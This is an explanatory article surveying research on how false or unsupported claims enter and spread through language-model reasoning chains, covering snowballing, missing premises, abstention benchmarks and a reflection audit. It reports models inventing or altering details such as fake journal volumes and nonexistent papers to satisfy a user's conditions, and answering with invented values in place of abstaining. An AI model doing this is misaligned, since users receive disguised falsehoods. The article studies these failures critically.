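# Long reasoning chains and the accumulation of unsupported intermediate claims

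## What a reasoning chain is and how errors are thought to build up in it

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called a reasoning chain, a chain of thought or a trace. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples of reasoning models. These models brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but they still give false answers to factual questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which some reasoning models did so more often than models that answer directly.

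One explanation for a wrong answer is that a step in the reasoning chain contains a false or unsupported statement, later steps build on it as if it were established, and the error ends up in the answer. This intuitive explanation combines several claims, each of which could be wrong on its own.

### How a chain grows

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a text of n tokens this amounts to

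p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

For each new token, the model's input includes the question and everything the model has already written. If the chain gives a composer's birth year at token 40, that year is part of the input for token 41 and every later token, including those in the answer. A year the model guessed becomes part of the input in the same way as a year given in the question.

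Wang and colleagues write the process as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and returns the intermediate text T and the answer A. A reasoning model writes this chain without being asked. Earlier models could also write one if a user asked for it, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the question was often enough.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn against concluding that word-by-word generation is itself the cause. One can write any probability distribution over whole texts as a product like the one above, and human speakers also produce one word after another. Errors build up only if the model, after making a false statement, tends to continue as if it were true and seldom takes it back. That tendency comes from training, so different training could weaken it.

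Models can also give false answers without a reasoning chain. Kalai and colleagues show that a model will get arbitrary facts wrong even if it learns from error-free text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. A theory of accumulating errors has to explain errors beyond these.

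### Kinds of faulty step

Researchers use "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, in different ways. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, apply the term to content that conflicts with the source or that nobody can verify, while Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. An unverifiable statement that happens to be true would count as a hallucination under the first definition but not the second, so narrower terms are useful here.

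An intermediate claim is a single checkable statement inside a chain. It is unsupported if it does not follow from the question, sound earlier steps, or a fact that the model reliably reproduces. An unsupported claim may be true by luck. If it is false or refers to something that does not exist, it is a fabricated claim. A propagated error is a step that follows correctly from earlier steps but is unsound because one of them is false.

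The chain below, including its people and places, is invented. The model is asked how old the architect of the Marren Bridge was when the bridge opened. Suppose the architect was Ida Voss, born in 1871, and the bridge opened in 1912, so the right answer is 41. Of these facts, the model can reliably produce only the architect's name.

| Step | Text of the invented chain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The architect of the Marren Bridge was Ida Voss. | Supported, since the model reliably knows it |
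| 2 | The bridge opened in 1912. | Unsupported but true: a lucky guess |
| 3 | Voss was born in 1881. | Fabricated: a wrong guess |
| 4 | Her daughter's biography gives the same year. | Fabricated: there is no such book |
| 5 | 1912 − 1881 = 31, so she was 31. | Propagated error: correct subtraction from a false year |
| 6 | Let me check. 1912 minus 1881 is indeed 31. | Reflection, which tests the subtraction and leaves the year alone |

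The model then answers 31. In step 6, reflection means any passage in which the model returns to an earlier claim to check, doubt or restate it.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 all contain something false, but correcting the birth year in step 3 would also correct step 5. Counting false steps therefore overstates how often a model makes a new error. Step 4 is logically a new error because it does not follow from step 3, but the model probably would not have written it without first guessing the birth year, since the imaginary book serves only to support that year. One false claim can lead to another by serving as a premise or by prompting the model to invent support for it.

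### The four links, and two additions

Spelled out, the proposed mechanism has four links:

1. An unsupported claim enters the chain.
2. Later steps rely on it.
3. The model fails to correct it.
4. It changes the answer.

Researchers can test each of these links separately. In the bridge example, they could ask for Voss's birth year on its own, many times, to see whether the model knows it. They could also replace 1881 with another year by hand and see how the later steps use it, whether the model disputes it, and whether the answer changes. The mechanism fails if any one link fails. For example, if the question had asked only for the architect's name, the false birth year would not have affected the answer.

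The share of chains that go wrong in this way is the product of four rates, each conditional on the links before it. If fabricated claims entered half of all chains, and each later link then held half the time, one chain in sixteen would reach a wrong answer this way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on synthetic tasks in which models reached correct answers from invalid chains, so a faulty chain does not always produce a wrong answer.

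A related and common claim is that longer chains are more likely to contain an error. If each step had the same independent chance p of introducing an error, and no error were ever corrected, a chain of n steps would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. But long chains are supposed to give a model the chance to notice a mistake and go back, which the formula leaves out.

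The other is that training worsens the problem when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct (an outcome reward), because an unsupported step that happens to lead to the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the chains of a stronger model, does not necessarily penalise unsupported steps either.

Researchers have not settled any of this. Wang and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, which reports that reasoning models tend to amplify errors in the chain rather than correct them. Hu and colleagues see growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but they also note a dispute over models trained with the full sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

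### The snowballing study of 2023

The idea is older than reasoning models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, neither of which wrote a long chain by default, on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the second was about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Questions in the third set listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two. The researchers chose the questions this way so that a wrong answer would come with a specific false claim, such as a factorisation or a flight, that they could extract and check.

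GPT-4 opened with Yes or No on 95.67% of questions and ChatGPT on 98.40%, and both justified the answer afterwards. These problems need several steps in sequence. On standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer, the type of network behind both models, cannot solve them in general within the computation for a single token, so the opening word was often a guess. GPT-4 got 83.40% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60.13%. In one case GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685.

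Zhang and colleagues then put the false claim to the same model in a new session, asking for instance whether the number was divisible by the proposed factor. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. These are averages over the three sets, and the rates varied widely between sets. ChatGPT rejected 96.6% of its faulty flights but only 36.9% of its false factorisations. The correct answer to the decisive question was always No, so a general lean towards No would have raised the figures.

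Still, many of the false claims did not come from missing knowledge. The researchers named the effect hallucination snowballing, in which the model over-commits to an early mistake and then makes others that it would otherwise avoid. They suspect exposure bias is the cause. In training, a model always continues text that someone else wrote and that is treated as correct, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a compatible account, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the text strengthens the learned association with the false output.

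Of the four links, this mainly supports the one in which later statements rely on earlier false ones. But the first error in the main experiment was the answer itself, which is the reverse of the order in a reasoning chain, so the experiment could not show an intermediate claim changing an answer.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing reasoning chains. With "Let's think step by step" added to the question, the models reasoned before answering. This removed most of the errors, and error rates fell to 3.87% for GPT-4 and 9.40% for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues stress that snowballed claims still appeared in 94.90% of GPT-4's remaining errors, but that was only 55 cases in 1,500 questions, compared with 1,086 when the answer came first. The proposed mechanism can be seen in one of ChatGPT's chains, which listed three flights out of a city that had only two and then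 used the nonexistent flight in the next step.

The figures are for models from 2023. Zhang and colleagues suggested training on examples that contain a wrong solution, then an apology, then the right solution. Wang and colleagues describe a later project, o1-journey, that built training chains with much the same pattern of error and backtracking.

### What the usual tests count

Studies of factual error in reasoning models rely heavily on TriviaQA, SimpleQA, HaluEval and TruthfulQA. All four tests score only the model's final output, not the claims inside its reasoning chain.

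TriviaQA and SimpleQA are used to test closed-book recall, which means answering factual questions from the model's parameters, without search or documents. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, built their dataset to test reading comprehension. They collected about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts and supplied about six documents per question in which to find the answer. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, used the questions without the documents and compared the model to a student taking a closed-book exam. They scored answers by string matching, which can mark correct answers wrong. When they checked 150 answers to a similar test that had been automatically marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong.

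SimpleQA is harder and its grading is finer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 4,326 short questions that at least one OpenAI model had answered incorrectly. Each question has a single answer on which two human trainers independently agreed. The researchers estimate the test's own error rate at around 3%. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the reference answer is marked incorrect even if it adds "I am not totally sure".

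The question-answering part of HaluEval measures how well a model recognizes false answers. Li and colleagues took 10,000 existing questions and had ChatGPT write a plausible false answer to each. The model under test sees a question with either the right answer or the false one, and judges whether the answer is hallucinated. ChatGPT scored 62.59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This score is much weaker evidence about whether a model would have made the false claims itself.

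*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model that answers "arthritis" may have learned the misconception from its training text, without any faulty reasoning chain. "No comment" counts as truthful, so Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately. In the multiple-choice version, the model cannot decline to answer, and its score is the share of probability it gives to the true answers.

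Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, leaves out a distinction that matters a great deal here. A model that gets no credit may have stated a falsehood, or it may have abstained, that is, declined to answer or replied that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post, compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
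|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives nearly three times as many false answers. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of questions correctly and 90.5% incorrectly, while the reasoning model o1-mini answered 8.1% correctly and 63.4% incorrectly. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that o1-mini may have used its reasoning to recognise when it did not know the answer. If so, reasoning reduced the number of false answers, an improvement that the accuracy figures do not show.

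One remedy, which Wei and colleagues discuss, is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − p(1 − q), which is better than abstaining only if q is above p/(1 + p). With p = 9, that threshold is 90%. Plain accuracy sets p at 0, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most leaderboards score them this way.

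A model's overall accuracy can fall even as the answers it gives become more reliable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded the model Qwen3-8B for admitting uncertainty as well as for being right. On PopQA, another recall test, the model then abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but its overall accuracy fell slightly. Abstaining earns no credit in overall accuracy, so if the model in the bridge example had noticed at step 6 that it did not know Voss's birth year and declined to answer, it would have scored zero, just as it did for "31".

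## How unsupported claims enter a chain

In the bridge example, the model gave Ida Voss's birth year as 1881 because it did not know the real one. Missing knowledge is the most obvious source of false statements in a chain, but there are at least three others. A model may misstate a fact that it gets right when asked directly, make up a premise that the question leaves out, or alter or invent facts to meet a condition that the user has set. Teaching a model more facts would fill gaps in its knowledge but do little about errors in how it uses the information it has.

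### Facts the model does not know

After the words "Voss was born in", a model will probably write a year whether or not it has learned the right one. Training makes a plausible year much more likely than an absurd one, so a guess tends to look just like a fact the model has learned.

Unsupported claims are easy to see in academic references, because each reference has many small parts that anyone can check. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, collected 1,000 references that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote from memory, and had students look up each one. In one reference to a real paper, "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks", the model got the title, journal, page numbers and five of the six authors right, but gave the year as 2021 and the volume as 22, number 1. The paper came out in 2023, in volume 24, as number 43. The journal publishes one volume a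 year, so the wrong volume fits the wrong year.

Another reference was to a 2020 review article on "privacy-preserving knowledge distillation" that does not exist. It listed three authors and gave a volume and page range in the journal IEEE Access. With reasoning switched on, the models invented 57 references outright, 25 of them to surveys. Niimi points out that adding "survey" or "review" to almost any topic produces a believable title.

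These references come from final answers, and Niimi did not examine the chains behind them. The best source for a measurement inside the chain is *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, a study of maths problems by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They traced each wrong answer back to the first faulty step and checked whether the model lacked the fact that the step needed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, lacked that fact in 3.80% of all answers, or about 11% of the wrong ones.

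That share would probably be much higher for questions about bridges and birthdays. Maths problems draw on a small stock of facts that appear many times in the training data, whereas Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays concerns facts that appear only once.

### Known facts misstated inside a chain

Most of the errors in the same study were instead what Hu and colleagues call context-sensitive factual hallucinations. In these, the model has the relevant knowledge but gets a fact wrong while reasoning because the surrounding text has influenced it.

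The study counts arithmetic and algebra as facts, as one of its cases shows. Qwen3-4B-Base had to add up the proper divisors of 284 (the divisors smaller than 284 itself), then do the same for the result. It correctly reached 220 and listed all eleven proper divisors of 220, but added them up to 304 instead of 284.

To separate these errors from ignorance, Hu and colleagues gave 2,500 maths problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct and to a reasoning model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, acted as judge and compared each final answer with a reference solution. Each wrong answer then went through four steps:

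1. The judge finds the earliest sentence that sends the solution off course.
2. If that sentence contradicts the question or an earlier step, the judge labels it a context conflict. An example would be writing that a line is 5 units long when the question gives 3.
3. Otherwise the judge treats the sentence as a factual error and rewrites it as a self-contained question. If the chain claims that a² + b² = 11 when a + b = 5 and ab = 6, the new question gives the two conditions and asks for a² + b², which is 13.
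4. The tested model answers the new question without seeing the rest of the chain. A wrong answer counts as a knowledge gap, and a right one means that the original error was context-sensitive.

The researchers repeated the analysis of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's chains with a second judge:

| Result | Judged by Qwen3-235B-A22B | Judged by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.32% | 64.40% |
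| Context-sensitive error | 22.76% | 21.00% |
| Context conflict | 7.12% | 10.20% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.80% | 4.40% |

Context-sensitive errors make up about 68% of the wrong answers according to the first judge and 59% according to the second. Hu and colleagues report a similar share for the reasoning model, nearly 70%, with even fewer knowledge gaps. The result resembles that of the snowballing study, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own false claims when given those claims in a new session.

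But the test does not show that the context caused all of these errors. Suppose a model gets a certain sum wrong one time in ten, whatever text comes before it. After each mistake, it would still pass the isolated question 90% of the time, so the method would label nine in ten mistakes as context-sensitive even though the context had no effect. A better test would run the same step many times, both from the original chain and in isolation, and compare the error rates. The isolated question may also be easier, since the model can work through it at length instead of stating the result in one line.

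A second experiment in the study gives better evidence that surrounding text matters. The large Qwen model added misleading but irrelevant conditions to existing maths problems, with instructions to leave the correct answer unchanged. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 94.76% to 81.50% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 86.20% to 80.20% on the harder MATH-500. However, the added text was in the question, not in Qwen3-4B-Thinking's own chain. If the large model sometimes changed the correct answer by accident, the true effect is smaller.

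The 68% figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of the effect of context. It is more convincing as evidence that the model has the knowledge it needs. A model that adds eleven numbers correctly in isolation does not need to learn how to add, whether its earlier mistake was due to the surrounding text or to chance.

### Premises missing from the question

Sometimes the user leaves out information the model needs. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a missing-premise problem as one that had exactly one valid answer until someone removed a premise. The paper's simplest example asks for the value of *a* and gives no other information. DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens about it and answered 2.

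*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chain that shows how an unsupported value enters. The question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had deleted the text before the question, so the model had neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot. The reasoning model s1.1-32B soon wrote that the length was missing and that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried 5 metres, on the grounds that textbook ladders are often that long. It also tried 6 metres and 3√2 metres, and worked backwards from the multiple-choice options. Its final answer was 6√2 metres per second, with no mention of the missing length.

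Writing "suppose the ladder is 5 metres long" is not an error in itself. The supposition becomes an unsupported claim when the model drops the word "suppose" and answers as if the question had supplied the number. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, build this distinction into a scoring rule:

| Response to an incomplete problem | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 |
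| Gives a formula that contains the unknown quantity | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| Gives a definite answer and states the assumption behind it | −0.3 |
| Gives a definite answer based on an invented value, without saying so | −1.0 |

For a ladder of length L whose foot moves away from the wall at speed v, the formula would be v√(L² − 9)/3. This reply is useful and requires no invented facts. Tong and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers to complete problems lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on 274 incomplete problems from 22.81 to 8.66.

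The broadest measurements come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Besides missing premises, these cover matters that nobody knows, matters of opinion, and false premises, as in a question about when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Two of the reasoning models were fine-tuned versions of ordinary models in the test, which makes for a close comparison:

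| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning version) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning version) | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning versions answered more questions correctly, but their abstention recall was 24 percentage points lower on average. A small language model judged which replies were abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is accurate enough for a gap this large, provided it errs equally often on both types of model.

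When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 abstained on incomplete science questions 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

o1 is also an exception in the study by Fan and colleagues. They removed one number from each of 582 grade-school problems and checked by hand that the problems no longer had a solution. o1 abstained on 55.7% of them, the highest rate in the study, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o, which does not write a long chain. Other reasoning models did far worse, with o3-mini at 23.7% and DeepSeek-R1 at 16.5%. So training a model to reason does not have to cost it the ability to abstain, although OpenAI has not published enough about o1 to explain the difference.

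Fan and colleagues also checked whether the models had noticed the gap. GPT-4o read the chains step by step and marked any step that expressed doubt about whether the problem had a solution:

| Model | Chains that express doubt | Answers that abstain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| s1.1 32B | 100% | 16.0% |

On incomplete problems, DeepSeek-R1 first expressed doubt at about the second step on average. It then revisited the question, guessed at the user's intention and tried out assumptions, and its responses were more than twice as long as for complete problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem has a solution but do not abstain when it has none.

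Doubt in a chain is weak evidence that the model has noticed a problem with the question, because reasoning models often express doubt about answerable questions too. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted uncertainty inside the chain as abstention, precision fell, meaning a larger share of the apparent abstentions were on questions that had an answer. The fall was large for s1.1, which its makers trained to write "Wait" and to criticise itself.

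Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a stricter measure. Their judge, which they checked against human annotations, decides whether the chain shows that the model recognised that information was missing. The frontier models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete questions. They then trained two open reasoning models on such questions with reinforcement learning. After this training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model recognised it in 64.7% and abstained in 52.7%.

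If a model recognises the gap every time it abstains, these figures imply that the Qwen model overlooked the missing information in about 22% of cases and recognised the gap but answered anyway in about 14%. For the DeepSeek model, the shares are about 35% and 12%. Overlooking the gap was therefore the more common failure after this training, whereas the doubt figures suggest a different pattern for untrained models.

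### Instructions that known facts do not meet

A complete question can also push a model towards false claims if the user adds a condition that is hard to meet. Niimi designed the experiment on references to test this. The prompt asked for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where many of the best-known papers appeared at conferences and not in journals. The models could not search, and they had to fill in every field, including volume, number and pages. They could not answer that they did not know, and could express doubt only through a confidence score next to each reference.

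Each model answered once with reasoning and once without, except that Gemini 3 Flash used a little reasoning in the second setting because users cannot switch it off completely. That gave 250 references per setting. Niimi counted three types of error. A violation is a real paper that is not a journal article. A distortion is a real paper with details altered to make it look like a journal article, and a fabrication is a paper that does not exist.

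| Model and setting | Violations | Distortions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 74.8% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 13.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 66.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 26.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% |

One of the paper's tables lists GPT-5.2's fabrication rate without reasoning as 8.8%, but the count of 20 in 250 is 8.0%. The rise in distortions is statistically significant for both models, but the rise in fabrications is significant only for Gemini. GPT-5.2's increase from 20 to 27 fabrications could be due to chance.

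Without reasoning, a model accurately cited the Informer paper on forecasting as a conference paper, which broke the rule. With reasoning, a model cited Autoformer, another forecasting paper, with the right authors and title, but listed it in an IEEE journal instead of at the NeurIPS conference and made up a matching volume, issue and page numbers. This kind of error is harder to catch than an entirely invented paper, because a search for the title finds a real one.

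Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions that are hard to detect. The figures support this only in part. GPT-5.2's violations fell by 61.6 percentage points, while its distortions and fabrications together rose by 8.8 points. Assuming no reference has more than one type of error, the share of references with none of the three rose from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from about 21% to 49% for Gemini. Violations apparently fell mostly because the models cited real journal articles, as the user had asked.

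Niimi separately counted accurate references, meaning those that cited real papers with correct details, whether or not the papers appeared in a journal. With reasoning, this count rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. Reasoning also increased the number of invented or altered references in both models.

It is also uncertain whether the models knew the facts they distorted. Niimi infers that they did, because models can usually reproduce other papers with as many citations as Autoformer almost word for word. A direct test would be to ask the same model, in a separate session, where the Autoformer paper was published, much as Hu and colleagues did with their isolated questions.

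### Which errors more training data would fix

More training data would help most where the model lacks a fact. If the training text had mentioned Ida Voss's birth year often enough, the model would not have needed to guess it.

Training text cannot supply a missing premise, such as the length of a ladder that the user forgot to describe. The model has to learn to ask for the quantity, leave it unknown or abstain. Gu and colleagues raised the Qwen model's abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6% by changing what training rewarded. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention using only a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, which told the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

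Misstating a known fact is also a failure of use, though there is no sharp line between failing to use knowledge and lacking it. A model might give the right birth year in six out of ten attempts when asked only that question. Further exposure to the fact could make the model more reliable inside a chain as well. Knowing a fact is therefore a matter of degree, which asking about it once in isolation cannot measure.

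Strict instructions lead to more than one kind of error. When the model alters the details of a paper it has learned well, it is failing to use what it learned. An invented paper may instead mean that the model hasn't learned any real article that fits, and training it on more articles would help if suitable ones exist. If none exist, the only accurate reply is to say so, and Niimi recommends that prompts allow that answer.

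Even a gap in knowledge explains only why the model could not write 1871, not why it wrote 1881 instead of saying that it did not know. Some facts will always appear too rarely in training data for a model to learn them, so part of the remedy is for the model to say when it does not know.

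## How reflection can strengthen a false claim

After a model writes a wrong birth year, reflection gives it a chance to retract the error. In step 6 of the bridge example, the model used that chance to recheck a subtraction that was already correct. It could have done worse by going over the year again and making up more support for it, as it did with the biography in step 4, which would have left it more committed to 1881.

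Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, argue that many false answers arise when reflection strengthens a false claim. They examined chains by DeepSeek-R1 claim by claim and found more reflection in the chains that ended in wrong answers. Their design cannot establish whether the reflection caused the errors.

### A closed domain of internet standards

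To judge every claim in a chain, the researchers needed a subject with a complete public record. They chose Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define how internet protocols work. Each RFC has a fixed title, author and date, and many replace an older RFC. DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions about these documents and then answered each question five times. Human reviewers, helped by a language model, compared the answers with the documents and sorted the questions into four groups:

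| Group | What the question asks | Condition for inclusion | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | A fact about an RFC, such as its date or the RFC it replaced | At least four of five answers wrong, and the answers consistent | 439 of 702 |
| Type I control | Why a protocol works as it does | All five answers correct and consistent | 500 of 540 |
| Type II | Why something is so, with three false facts built into the question | At least four of five answers fail to correct all three | 484 of 863 |
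| Type II control | The same kind of question as Type II | All five answers correct all three false facts | 92 of 863 |

Lu and colleagues call Type I "seen but unlearned". They assume that DeepSeek-R1 was trained on these public documents but failed to retain the fact, though they did not check its training data.

In one Type I chain, DeepSeek-R1 was asked which RFC had been replaced by RFC 3866, a document about language tags in the directory protocol LDAP. It wrote that RFC 3866 dealt with message IDs in email, and it added invented details each time it returned to this false claim. Several sentences later, it gave the document a full title, also about email. Then it wrote out what a search for the document would show, including the false title and an invented author. It wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

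To follow such chains, the researchers drew them as graphs. Each claim is a point, with arrows to any later claims that build on it. A reflection link joins a passage to the earlier claim it revisits, and a branch ends where the model drops a claim. In a graph of the bridge example, arrows would run from steps 2 and 3 to step 5, and a reflection link would join step 6 to step 5. No reflection link would lead back to step 3, where the wrong year first appeared.

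### Confidence as feedback plus agreement with the prompt

Lu and colleagues offer a simple equation for what happens when a model returns to a claim. Its confidence in the claim changes by

Δconf = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here f is feedback from the latest reasoning, which can count for or against the claim, g reflects how closely the claim agrees with the user's prompt, and α sets the weight of each. The researchers assume that training on instructions makes a model favour claims that fit what the user wrote.

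Suppose a user asks why Ida Voss was only 31 when her bridge opened. While reflecting, the model recalls that she already had a long career by then, which counts against a birth year of 1881, so f is −0.2. But 1881 fits the age in the question, so g is +0.4. If α is 0.5, the model's confidence in 1881 rises by 0.1, even though the only evidence it considered was against that year.

One of the Type II chains follows this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 was asked why certain network nodes must validate a UDP checksum, which catches damaged data, to prevent the forging of an HMAC, a code that depends on a secret key. The premise is false. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than once that the secret key should already prevent forgery. Each time, it then generated possible explanations that would make the question sensible, such as the HMAC travelling inside the data that the checksum covers. It concluded that the RFC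 probably requires the check.

The equation remains a hypothesis. Lu and colleagues did not estimate α, f or g, and they acknowledge that they judged confidence by reading the chains rather than measuring it. By their own account, the model's confidence declined in the RFC 3866 chain, as statements gave way to questions.

An appendix contains one numerical proxy, an uncertainty score for each claim, but the scores are too unreliable to support the equation. In Type I outputs, average uncertainty was 13% lower in the last two-thirds of the text than in the first third, compared with 6% lower in the control group. This would suggest growing confidence in the chains that went wrong. However, the researchers also split the same outputs at the halfway point and at two-thirds, and the results are inconsistent. Weighting the parts by length gives an overall average for Type I of about 0.28, 0.32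 or 0.34, depending on the split.

### What the audit counted

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini annotated the chains under human supervision. It marked each false or unverifiable claim as hallucinated, decided whether the chain went on to accept, correct or reject it, and counted reflections. The main results cover three of the four groups:

| Measure | Type I control | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per chain | 36.77 | 52.66 | 38.67 |
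| Share of claims that are hallucinated | 0.68% | 12.78% | 18.14% |
| Reflections per chain | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
| Hedging words per chain, such as "perhaps" | 16.92 | 37.14 | 25.67 |
| Average repetitions of each key claim | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.06 |
| Share of the model's own false claims that it kept | 73.68% | 45.55% | 55.97% |

Type I chains contain 2.12 times as many reflections as the control chains, partly because they are longer. Per 100 claims, there are about 12 reflections in the control group and 18 in both Type I and Type II. The paper also reports "220% more" hedging words in Type I, but the increase from 16.92 to 37.14 is about 120%.

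The annotation may have widened the gap in false claims. GPT-4o-mini's prompt included a verdict on the final answer, which may have made it more likely to mark steps as false in chains that ended wrongly.

In the failed Type I chains, the model corrected or rejected more than half of the false claims, whereas we would expect it to keep most of them if reflection mainly strengthened them. It kept a larger share in the control group, where the answers were still right, but those chains contained fewer than one false claim on average. Key claims recurred barely more often in Type I than in the control group, so repetition isn't good evidence of strengthening there either. They recurred more often in Type II, where the user's question had already stated some of them.

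The results for planted errors were similar. In Type II chains, DeepSeek-R1 adopted 25.93% of the false facts in the question, corrected 28.94% by giving a replacement, and rejected 45.13% without giving one. It resisted about three-quarters of them, even though the researchers had selected these chains for failure. Missing one error out of three was enough for an answer to fail.

The model also made an average of 5.25 false claims of its own in each of these chains, more than the three in the question. Lu and colleagues found cases in which the model recognised a planted error and then invented facts to reconcile it with the question. These cases are the best evidence in the audit for their explanation, but they are selected examples, and Lu and colleagues do not report how common they are.

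### Whether reflection causes the errors

Lu and colleagues chose their groups by outcome, comparing questions that DeepSeek-R1 almost always got wrong with questions it always got right. A model is likely to reflect more on questions it cannot answer. The missing knowledge would then cause both the reflection and the wrong answer, so the failed chains would contain more reflection even if reflection did no harm.

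Type I also differs from its control group in asking for a single fact, such as a date or a document number, rather than an explanation. The prompt for the control questions called for misleading ones that would provoke hallucinations, yet DeepSeek-R1 answered 500 of 540 correctly in all five attempts. A model can often build a sound explanation from general knowledge of networks, but it can't work out the number of an obsolete document that way.

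A fairer comparison would set Type II against its own control group, since both contain planted errors, but the behavioural table omits that group. The paper does report that the control chains, in which the model rejected all the false facts, averaged 1,254 tokens, slightly more than the 1,173 in Type II.

Selection also explains the paper's report that hallucinations got through in 62.54% and 56.08% of cases. These figures are the shares of candidate questions that passed the filters for Type I (439/702) and Type II (484/863). They reflect how hard it was to collect failures from questions written to produce them, so they are weak evidence of how often DeepSeek-R1 would be wrong in ordinary use.

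The paper also reports that the model resisted the planted errors in only 10.66% of cases (92 of 863). A question counted only if all five answers corrected all three errors, for a total of fifteen corrections. A model that caught each error independently 86% of the time would do this on only about one question in ten. The 10.66% figure therefore greatly understates how often the model resisted a single error, although the size of the Type II group shows that it did worse than 86% on many questions.

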